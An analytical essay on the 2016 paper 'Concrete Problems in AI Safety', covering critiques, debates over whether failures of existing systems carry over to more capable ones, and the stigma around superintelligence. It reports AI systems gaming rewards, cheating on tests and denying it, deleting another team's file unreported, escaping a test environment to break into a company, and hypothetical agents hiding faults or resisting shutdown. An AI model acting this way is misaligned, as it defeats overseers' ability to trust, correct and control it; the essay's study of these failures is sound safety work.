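A concrete experiment can still leave out most of what happens when people use a system. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the original paper's five problems with real incidents and found that its categories missed much of the social setting.

Raji and Dobbe used two fatal car crashes as their examples for safe exploration. In May 2016, about six weeks before "Concrete Problems" appeared, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Press reports concentrated on what the cars had failed to perceive. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public, where failures were likely,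 and that US accident investigators put more weight on how people had used the safety measures.

In both the Uber and Tesla cases, the safety feature existed and worked, but people failed to use it. The Uber operator was looking at a phone. The company had a second layer of supervision, because managers could check recordings of how operators behaved, so the case only superficially resembles the absent supervisor problem in "AI Safety Gridworlds". Managers rarely checked the recordings, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken control at any moment, but he relied on the system too much and did not understand its limits. Tesla's method of checking his attention did not work.

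For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose a cancer advice tool that IBM's Watson division built for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so Watson drew on treatment guidelines and published studies, a proxy objective of the kind Amodei and colleagues had described. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the project closed, no physician had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

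Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is less convincing as a criticism of "Concrete Problems". Netflix released viewing data for a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe used the lawsuit to argue that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because it falls on others. That is an important problem, but a harm that a company knowingly accepts is not an accident as "Concrete Problems" uses the term.

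The car crashes are harder to set aside, since nobody intended them. A defender of the paper can fairly reply that if the cars had recognised the truck and the pedestrian, the supervision would not have mattered. Three kinds of incident, chosen to fit three definitions, also can't show how often social causes dominate. Even so, the cases expose a gap in the feedback researchers get from experiments. A researcher who tests an agent in a simulator learns about the agent but not about whether managers will watch the recordings, and improving the penalty function won't help her find out. Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to build their categories from real incidents, which would have made the subject more concrete in the everyday sense but harder to experiment on.

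### Searching where the light is

One charge against the agenda in "Concrete Problems" (2016) is that researchers chose problems they could make progress on and then persuaded themselves that those problems mattered. According to the blog post *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), most machine learning researchers thought that advanced AI was too far away for anyone to make progress on its risks yet, and that the approach in "Concrete Problems" was good machine learning but had no additional value against superintelligence.

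Choosing a more tractable problem can be reasonable even when solving it would reduce risk by less. Suppose that solving problem A would reduce a risk by 10 units and a year's work has a 1% chance of solving it, while solving problem B would reduce the risk by 1 unit and a year's work has a 30% chance. The expected benefit of a year's work is 0.1 units for A and 0.3 for B, so B is the better choice. If solving B would reduce the risk by only 0.2 units, its expected benefit falls to 0.06 and A is better. If B is irrelevant to the risk, working on it has no expected benefit, however easy it is. Tractability is therefore a legitimate reason to choose a problem as long as researchers also estimate its relevance honestly.

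The choice of problems suggests that Amodei and colleagues also considered relevance. Distributional shift offered the easiest experiments, since they had data, a known failure and a measure of success. But they also included side effects and reward hacking, on which there was little earlier work to build, and they said that fully solving reward hacking seemed very difficult. Amodei told Baum that a system more powerful than humans with these same problems would produce the scenarios Bostrom described.

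A comparison with Steinhardt's essay, however, suggests that tractability probably narrowed the list of problems, though it can't explain every omission. Of the five areas Steinhardt had recommended a year earlier, "Concrete Problems" keeps learning values and learning from weak evidence, mainly as scalable oversight. It leaves out formal specification and the study of particular risks, both of which are hard to turn into experiments on neural networks. The paper notes that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Transparency is also missing from the five problems, although it suited experiments well and Olah was already known for his work on visualisation. The paper lists it as a related problem that other people were working on.

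MIRI also lacked advanced systems to test, and *MIRI's Approach* acknowledges that the task is daunting when nobody has a smarter-than-human machine to work with. According to Steinhardt's essay, MIRI studied problems that remain even in simplified settings, such as an AI with unlimited computing power or goals that are easy to specify, and hoped to generalise later. "Concrete Problems" also simplified the task, but by working with systems that were too weak to be very dangerous. Both groups could have been studying the wrong problems, but the "Concrete Problems" researchers had a better chance of finding out, at least about the systems they could test.

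Christiano, who co-wrote the paper's agenda of tractable problems, made a version of the charge six years later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to a pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky. He thought that many projects meant to help with alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) made no progress on its key difficulties, partly because people drift towards "whatever research is most tractable" and are not picky enough about what it helps with. He was describing the field in 2022 and did not single out the 2016 paper.

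Christiano also explained why the habit is riskier in alignment than in other fields. Researchers in other fields choose many of their problems because they are tractable or just barely out of reach, so they can usually expect to make progress. People chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has established that it is solvable. Christiano also expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not necessarily force anyone to solve it. Researchers would then be unusually dependent on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

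Christiano still saw value in experiments. He argued that Yudkowsky conflated two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt and that they can't learn about it from earlier failures. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because researchers could already study toy models of alignment failures. This answers Muehlhauser's 2014 objection, because if a system is too dangerous to test repeatedly, researchers have more reason to test the systems that come before it. But researchers can't determine from experiments alone which of those systems are good models of the dangerous one, since, as Christiano put it, reality does not "tell us clearly which analogies are the right ones".

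## Continuity between existing and far more capable systems

Experiments on existing systems help prevent a catastrophe only if what researchers learn from them still holds for far more capable systems. A speech recogniser or a game-playing agent in 2016 was not going to cause a global disaster. In Open Philanthropy's case for funding that year, Karnofsky wrote that the risks that worried him "do not apply to today's AI systems". The argument that work on an agent that steers around vases lowers the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on the continuity premise, the claim that failures of existing systems are the same in kind as those of far more capable ones.

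The strong form of the premise is that more capable systems will fail in the same ways as existing ones but cause more harm. Reward hacking in a boat race would then be the same problem as reward hacking in a system that runs a power grid. The weak form is that insights and methods from existing systems will apply to later ones, even if those also fail in new ways. Similarly, an engineer can learn about metal fatigue from small bridges, although a long bridge may also collapse in a wind that a small one would survive.

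Either form could be true without the other. An old failure might persist after the old remedies stop working, or old methods might work on new failures. If both forms are false, work on existing systems can still improve products and bring people into the field, but its results will not make advanced AI safer.

### The smiling-faces exchange

Two people who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems" had argued with Yudkowsky about continuity at the October 2013 meeting. In MIRI's published transcript, Yudkowsky says he trusts statistical guarantees only for the situations they cover. If a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, he is happy to trust the next draw from the same barrel. But if an AI is tested 10,000 times in simulation and then used once in the real world, the last trial does not come from the same barrel. He called this a context change, and he expected an especially large one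 when an AI became superintelligent.

His example was an AI meant to make people happy. Its actual goal is to produce smiles, but its programmers don't know that. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it behaves well in all 10,000 trials. Once it is powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers its surroundings with smiley faces without making anyone happier.

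Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said it had "a very brittle model of the world". Amodei argued that the AI would need a detailed understanding of what makes people smile before it could get them to do so. He found it weird that programmers would give such a sophisticated system such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and had achieved its goal both before and after the change. He said the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

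Steinhardt then argued that the world changes all the time. Google might move its home page to a new address, for example, and an AI that could not cope with ordinary changes would break down long before it became superintelligent. He asked why Yudkowsky considered these fundamentally different problems. Yudkowsky answered that they were similar "on a sufficiently fundamental level", and that this was why there was any hope at all. He accepted some continuity, then, but expected many things to change between subhuman AI and superintelligence.

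Amodei also suggested that safety and competence might go together, because many AIs that could otherwise end the world might first make crippling mistakes about how the world works and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky thought an AI must work to be safe but could work without being safe, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong values. Steinhardt later used this contrast in his 2015 essay.

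Steinhardt accepted at the meeting that specifying what an AI should value was a real problem, but he expected people to have plenty of incentive to solve it before AI became superhuman. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt could name only partial efforts, such as programs that watch a person drive and infer that she prefers smooth road to bumpy road and wants to stay on the road. The programmers had sorted the road types beforehand, and Steinhardt did not claim that this was close to a general solution.

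The smiling AI combines two of the problems that appeared in "Concrete Problems" three years later. Smiles stop tracking happiness when a system pursues them hard enough, which is reward hacking, and the failure appears only after a distributional shift. Steinhardt and Amodei did not dispute that both kinds of failure occur, but they doubted that such a capable system could fail so crudely.

### Amodei's position in 2016

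By August 2016, Amodei was describing something very similar as a route to disaster. In the interview that Conn transcribed, he told Baum that many of the long-term risks were instances of the problems in the paper, naming side effects and reward hacking before extending the claim to all five. He stated the premise in its strong form, saying that if an AI system more powerful than humans had those problems, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing".

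He also endorsed the weak form. He hoped that the problems researchers could attack now would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues", and thought the work would be highly relevant if they did it in the right way. In the meantime, he wanted them to stick to the kinds of system that people had already built or would soon build. If extreme scenarios arose later, researchers would be better equipped to think about them.

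Amodei had moved from finding one such failure implausible in a capable AI to expecting that failures of this kind could lead to Bostrom's scenarios. He did not tell Baum why his view had changed, or mention the earlier argument. The change was smaller than it appears, because later in the 2013 meeting he had allowed that a context change affecting an AI's values "might very well happen", particularly if its designers had done a poor job. His 2016 claim was close to one Yudkowsky had made at the 2013 meeting. Yudkowsky said he was not very worried about the statistical learning algorithms of the time, but would be much more worried if someone ran them on a computer the size of the moon.

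### A scale of increasing difficulty

Steinhardt argued for the premise on methodological grounds. In the January 2014 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, he recommended thinking about a sliding scale of complexity, from existing systems to those expected a few decades later, instead of reasoning abstractly about the form advanced AI would take. He thought that turning a very hard problem into "a continuous scale of problems of increasing difficulty" was a much better way to make progress.

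For side effects, the scale might start with a simulated room containing one vase. The next steps could be a room full of unfamiliar objects, a real room that the robot sees only through a camera, and a busy warehouse. If each step differs only a little from the one before, researchers can still find out why a method stops working when it does. The argument fails if the scale has a large gap, because success below the gap would be little evidence of what happens above it.

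Steinhardt had warned that easier problems might need a different kind of work from harder ones. Muehlhauser expected this to be common, but he still thought the easier problems could yield useful insights about the harder ones, even where the work looked very different.

MIRI adopted a similar method for part of its research. Jessica Taylor, who led its machine learning project, gave a talk in 2016 that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She took existing systems, supposed that they kept getting higher scores on their tasks, and asked what would go wrong. She assumed that future systems were likely to resemble more powerful versions of existing machine learning systems in many ways, though she was not confident that this was true. She also suggested that even if advanced AI looked different in most respects, the parts of it that used machine learning would be easier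 to study now, and later developments were unlikely to make them completely irrelevant.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had previously given significant weight to the argument that early technical work would probably be irrelevant, because AI techniques would change so much before the arrival of transformative AI (AI whose effects rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution). At the 2013 meeting he had also argued for waiting, because he thought the philosophical problems that interested Yudkowsky would be easier to solve with better AI to experiment on, in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI".

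He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He had come to think there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and if it came that soon, its techniques would be less likely to have changed beyond recognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early work has a 50% chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years and a 5% chance otherwise. The total chance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, and slightly more than half of it comes from the unlikely early scenario. A funder who expects the techniques to change can therefore still have good reason to pay for work on the existing ones.

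His other reason was that conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that a lot of work was worth doing no matter when transformative AI arrived. This reason is more relevant to the premise, but it depended on the judgment of the people he talked to, and several of his technical advisors were about to publish a list of such problems.

Karnofsky gave a longer account that September in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had expected advanced AI to work as a tool that gives people information and leaves them to act on it, rather than as an agent that pursues goals in the world. He had also guessed that programmers would generally be able to see how an AI reached its results. Learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning made him doubt both. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an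 effective tool, and both techniques made it very hard to see how a system reached its results. He was using existing systems as evidence about future ones, which assumes some continuity between them.

But this was a secondary reason for his growing concern about AI. Mainly, he had expected experts to have strong counterarguments to MIRI's views, and their reactions to Bostrom's book and to the January 2015 conference convinced him that they did not. He also did not think that dangerous behaviour would necessarily be visible early. In his May post, he described a reinforcement learning system that alters its own reward sensor so that it always reports the maximum, and then avoids being shut down. He noted that this might not happen until a system was quite sophisticated, although in his view the cause was already present in the training method.

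### Christiano's argument from prosaic AI

In November 2016, five months after "Concrete Problems" came out, Christiano made a more detailed case that advanced AI might resemble existing systems. He called an AI "prosaic" if it could match human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, and he thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build one. Learning algorithms with large amounts of data and computing power had already done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of thought.

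Developers would most likely train a superhuman prosaic AI by reinforcement learning, and nobody had a method for making such a system pursue what people want instead of a reward that is easy to calculate. Christiano imagined an automated company that maximises profit. It might make cheaper goods than human competitors, but also influence governments and extort rivals. While such companies were weak, laws could control them and everyone might benefit. The same objective would be dangerous if the companies became much more powerful than their owners and the police.

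In 2016, Christiano thought the alignment problem was nearly as tractable as it would be once prosaic AI existed, because researchers could already write a training program that might produce superhuman behaviour with enough computing power and adjustment. He accepted that having the real system might let them work several times faster, but did not expect that alone to lead to a solution.

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn the system's details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on which of several designs developers eventually use, and the likeliest design has a 40% chance. A researcher who works on that design now has a 40% chance of being right. If she waits until she knows the design, each hour of her work will be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as valuable. If the likeliest design had only a 2% chance, the factor would be 50, so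 waiting is more attractive when there are many possible designs. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were major architectural choices, and that there were relatively few of those.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AI and that a much deeper understanding of intelligence would have to come first. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that no method could work. He added that if someone did show it, this would be worth knowing early, because people would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe instead of expecting to solve the problem later.

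Christiano's argument supports the weak form of the continuity claim better than the strong one. If advanced systems come from the same kind of training as existing ones, researchers can start studying that training now. But existing systems may not yet show every important failure. In his example, an automated company becomes a serious danger only after it outgrows the people who are supposed to control it.

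### Failures that only capable systems can produce

Muehlhauser's main objection to the sliding scale was that engineers could not repeatedly test a self-improving AI, switch it off and adjust it. In MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained what that would require of a solution. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a particular strategy.

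A cleaning robot may seem to have stopped hacking its reward when it has just not found out how to reach its own camera. In a similar example from Taylor's talk, a person rates a robot's sandwiches, and the rating determines the robot's reward. A weak robot can raise its reward only by making better sandwiches, but a sufficiently capable one has an incentive to take the reward button from the person and press it. Until the robot reaches that level, more capability makes it more useful, and the experiments all seem to go well.

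Preventing reward hacking would not remove every incentive of this kind. Suppose the robot's goal really is to have a sandwich in the room, and simply making one has a 99.9% chance of success. Someone might still switch the robot off before it finishes. In Taylor's example, a plan that prevents people from interfering raises the chance to 99.9999%, cutting the risk of failure from one in 1,000 to one in a million. A robot that maximises its chance of success will choose that plan if it can find it. One of the agenda's eight research topics was therefore "mild optimization", which means designing a system that stops looking for better plans once it has one that is good enough.

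Taylor and colleagues also expected some familiar failures to get worse. When a program learns to play a video game for points, a better learner is more likely to find glitches that give it a high score without playing properly. A still more capable system might also be able to model what its programmers believe and want. If its objective were wrong, the programmers would want to correct it, so the system would have an incentive to hide the fault. The agents of 2016 could not model their programmers at all, so experiments on them could not show whether a remedy would still work when a system had this incentive. This is the best argument against the strong form of the premise, because the failure depends on abilities that existing systems did not have.

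The agenda still overlapped a good deal with "Concrete Problems". Taylor and colleagues retold a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The researchers wanted a system that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for help. They considered the underlying technical challenge the same as distributional shift in "Concrete Problems".

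They did set a higher standard for a solution, wanting guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period. They considered a method that included the right answer about 95% of the time inadequate. Taylor's talk described one approach, "Knows What It Knows" learning, that can meet this standard in simple cases. Suppose 16 rules for distinguishing the tanks fit the data so far, and one of them is correct. The learner answers when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. Each reply eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most 15 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

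This guarantee does not depend on the learner being weak, but it does require the correct rule to be on the list. Taylor pointed out that this is unrealistic because the real world is too complicated. The agenda added that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they heard about the system. Using the system would then change the data, and guarantees based on the earlier data would no longer apply.

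### If the techniques change

In 2018 a researcher who had attended an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety revived the argument Karnofsky had abandoned. The researcher compared AI safety with the problem of horse manure in 1890s cities. New York had more than 100,000 horses, and their waste was a growing threat to public health. A sensible engineer of the time would have looked for better ways to remove it. But cars replaced the horses, which made the problem irrelevant and created others, such as exhaust fumes, that nobody could have solved in advance.

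The comparison also shows that a problem can outlast its solutions. Pedestrians were at risk of collisions before and after cars replaced horses, but methods for controlling a runaway horse were no use for designing airbags or traffic lights. Similarly, advanced AI might still hack its rewards even if every remedy from 2016 had become obsolete. The strong form of the premise would then be true for reward hacking, but the weak form would be false for the remedies.

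The critic listed features of machine learning that might disappear within decades, including reinforcement learning, the separation of training from use, and the gradual adjustment of a model's parameters. Scalable methods for specifying rewards would matter only if most of these features survived. Some colleagues who read a draft replied that safety research might transfer from one set of techniques to the next. The critic agreed that the most philosophical work might transfer but was not convinced about the rest.

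A historical analogy can't show how likely such a change is. Researchers in 2016 also had reasons, at least Christiano's, to expect some resemblance between existing and future systems, whereas people who studied horse manure had no reason to expect cars to resemble horses. Eight years after the critique, developers still train the leading systems by adjusting the parameters of neural networks, and they still use reinforcement learning. The systems have otherwise changed a great deal, from agents that play a single game to language models that carry out long tasks with software. This is a moderately demanding test of the premise, but over a much shorter period than the critic had in mind.

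### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is the best of the five problems for testing continuity, because researchers have observed it in both the simple agents of 2016 and far more capable systems. In "Concrete Problems", Amodei and colleagues wrote that it might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time. By July 2026 it was easy to find. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

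Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, described the method. Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The results varied enormously:

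| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting this. This is as much a side effect as a reward hack, and it is the same failure as the cleaning robot breaking the vase, only in a different setting.

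The most serious recent case happened outside these tests. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The boat that circled a lagoon for points in 2016 was also reward hacking, but it harmed nobody. The failure persisted while the harm increased, which is good evidence for the strong form of the premise, at least for reward hacking and over this range of capability.

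In the October 2013 argument, Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that a sophisticated AI would pursue a crude measure at the expense of its purpose. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on that point, since some models sophisticated enough to break into a company's systems cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. But the AI he described behaved perfectly until it was powerful enough to cause a disaster, whereas reward hacking appeared early and often, in systems that people could study. That is closer to what Steinhardt expected, since he thought ordinary changes in the world would expose a fragile design long before superintelligence.

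The figures do not support a rule that more capable models cheat more. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable ones, took the seven best places in Gray Swan's ranking. This suggests developers can reduce reward hacking even as their systems improve, though the ranking does not show which methods worked or whether any go back to 2016. A low average can hide a weakness, because a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

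Some researchers think that minor cheating is a warning of worse behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported Gray Swan's results under a quotation that makes this claim about settings "where the stakes are higher". Researchers at Anthropic tested a related idea in 2025 by giving a language model invented documents that taught it ways to cheat, then training it by reinforcement learning on the kind of coding tasks that developers use in production. Misaligned behaviour increased on all six of their evaluations when the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, but did not increase in a comparison run that penalised cheating. InternetUA also mentioned an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

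These experiments give researchers a further reason to study small failures, because training a model to commit them can make it worse in other respects. They are also evidence for the weak form, since researchers can learn about serious misbehaviour by studying how it begins in coding exercises. However, the 2025 experiment tested one training procedure, with documents that made cheating easier to learn, so it doesn't show that every model that cheats on a small task would be dangerous with more power.

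Most of the models that the AI Security Institute tested would not admit to cheating, which resembles the concealment that Taylor and colleagues predicted. They imagined a system that hides a fault in its objective because it understands that its programmers would correct the fault, but a model might deny cheating for a simpler reason that doesn't require this understanding. In either case, researchers cannot rely on a model's own account to tell whether a remedy has worked.

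Gray Swan's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts what agents do, but an agent might still behave better when it recognises a test. Developers now look for related behaviour. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, neither of which would have made sense as a problem for an agent that learned to play Pong.

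The evidence therefore supports the strong form for reward hacking and some kinds of side effect, and the weak form for at least some methods of finding and reducing them. It covers only systems that people can still stop, examine and retrain. Muehlhauser's objection was about a system too capable for that, and no experiment has tested whether today's remedies would work on one. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually growing AI disasters that people could plot on a chart. The break-in at Hugging Face could be an early point on such a chart, but nobody knows whether later incidents would grow in small enough steps for people to learn from each one.

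## Avoiding the stigma of superintelligence

A researcher who accepted the continuity premise in 2016 could have opened a paper by saying that failures like the one in the boat race might one day end in catastrophe. But this would have risked her reputation, because superintelligence carried a stigma in machine learning. People thought less of a researcher for raising the subject, however good her arguments were. They might also have taken the rest of her work less seriously, which they would not have done if she had merely been wrong about how to train a network.

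### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had previously taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be so crowded and polluted in a few hundred years that people would be dying there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

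This is an argument about tractability, and Amodei, who had also worked at Baidu, could have agreed with much of it. He too wanted to work on problems where some progress was possible, but he thought such problems existed.

As Ng repeated the comparison, he left out most of the argument behind it. At a conference in March 2016, he said that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a written answer that HuffPost republished, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he also said that fears of killer AI were already causing policy makers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". The joke makes people who worry about AI look silly, and the complaint about resources implies that they also do harm. In June 2016, MIT Technology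 Review reported that some AI experts likewise believed speculation about superintelligent software was harmful, in this case to their own field.

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute noticed a similar attitude that summer while watching all four of the White House's symposia on AI. In her introduction to the interview with Amodei and Baum, she said researchers often insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues and "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". But when they described their own research, they talked about control, transparency and bias, which she thought were also issues for advanced AI. She did not count the speakers, and her employer wanted long-term risks to get more attention. Baum, who had attended one of the symposia, agreed. He thought many AI researchers cared about the effects of their work but found superintelligence remote, speculative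 and perhaps "a little odd".

Conn also answered Ng, arguing that overpopulation is already an issue on Earth, so people could try to solve it here and not have to worry about it later. Her answer works only if crowding on Mars would be the same kind of problem as crowding on Earth, which is the continuity premise again. Her answer also describes the approach of "Concrete Problems" quite well.

### What researchers thought in private

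Public remarks are a poor guide to what a whole field thinks, because people who find a subject embarrassing to defend may keep quiet. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers confidentially for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong opinions about it would not be overrepresented. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, so most of it took place before "Concrete Problems" could have influenced anyone.

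AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces a summary by Stuart Russell, included in the survey, of why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. If a system's objective depends on only k of the world's n variables, a system that optimises it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. For example, a building controller whose objective counts only the temperature may seal every air vent if that keeps the temperature a tenth of a degree closer to the target. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both would help it succeed at its task.

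Only 11% of respondents said that this was not a real problem, and another 19% said that it was real but unimportant. The other 70% considered it at least moderately important. They were much less keen on working on it at the time:

| Question | Less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| How valuable is it to work on Russell's problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | 63% | 28% | 8% |
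| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 26% | 42% | 33% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 11% | 41% | 47% |

If the same people answered the questions about importance and value, at least 33% of them (70 + 63 − 100) thought the problem was important but other work was more valuable at the moment. Ng argued something similar in 2015. The survey defined safety research broadly, which makes the support for it in the last row less surprising. Its examples included formal verification, making algorithms easier to interpret, and long-term existential risks, so a respondent could want more safety research without thinking about superintelligence.

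Respondents were more sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The survey described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely.

These numbers suggest that a paper for this audience could more easily keep the older concern about objectives that leave out important variables, which 70% of its readers took seriously, than the idea of an intelligence explosion, which half of them doubted. Amodei and colleagues started from the concern about objectives. Their account of side effects, in which an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to whatever it omits, is very close to Russell's point about n and k, without his claim about self-preservation.

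The survey has two weaknesses as a measure of stigma. It had no question about what respondents thought of colleagues who worked on superintelligence, so it measured disagreement with the ideas, not the harm of being associated with them. Respondents also had fewer citations than a sample of nonrespondents (2,741 on average, against 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years, against 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered such differences small. The differences probably matter little for estimating average opinion, but they matter more for measuring stigma because senior researchers have more influence over hiring.

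Researchers may also have misjudged one another's opinions. AI Impacts commented that it is hard to tell from what people say whether they are a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". More than half of the respondents thought they did not disagree much with the typical researcher about when AI would outperform people at every task, although their forecasts varied a lot. If they misjudged each other's opinions on risk as badly, some may have kept quiet about a concern that most of their colleagues shared.

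In early 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy contacted AI researchers they did not know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by May, when he published his case for funding. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most researchers had not spent much time on AI safety but seemed generally supportive.

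However, a few high-profile researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk were speaking to a potential funder, so they had a reason to be polite. If all ten missing researchers were strong sceptics, along with the "couple" he met, that would make 12 out of 35, or about a third. Even then, most researchers would not have been strongly opposed, but a third of a field is more than enough to maintain a stigma if it includes some of the most prominent people.

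"Concrete Problems" was written without the survey's results. Four of its authors advised Open Philanthropy, so the group may well have known about Karnofsky's conversations. Even so, they had reason to be cautious, because a few powerful sceptics can harm a young researcher's career even if many others quietly sympathise with her.

### How the paper kept its distance

Amodei and colleagues discussed superintelligence in a few sentences of their introduction. Citing Bostrom's book, they wrote that much of the public discussion of accidents had highlighted extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective function. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". For the second point they cited two academic critics of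 such discussions, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that people don't need the superintelligence scenarios, that these scenarios can lead to bad discussions, and that it is "usually" most productive to talk about practical issues with modern techniques. They did not write that the scenarios were impossible or unimportant, and someone who thought superintelligence was the greatest danger of the century could have agreed with all three statements.

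Other choices in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" created distance from superintelligence. The paper described its subject as accidents, and mentioned in brackets that public discussions often called it "AI safety". Before discussing any risk, it stated the authors' belief that AI would probably be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Bostrom's institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" in its review of related efforts. The label fits some of the work poorly. One paper cited there is about how a machine could learn the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent, which is a technical question close to scalable oversight. Another, by Daniel Dewey, is about designing rewards in reinforcement learning. By 2016 Dewey worked for Open Philanthropy, and the acknowledgements thank him for helpful discussions. The heading therefore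 grouped researchers more by where they came from than by what they had written. Machine learning researchers who disliked futurism could see from it that the authors did not consider themselves futurists, although the two groups read and helped each other.

Google's announcement went further than the paper, which had warned only of what could happen when people invoked extreme scenarios. In the announcement, Olah called most previous discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". OpenAI had called the same problems "very practical" a day earlier, so the two companies gave their readers rather different reasons to care about them.

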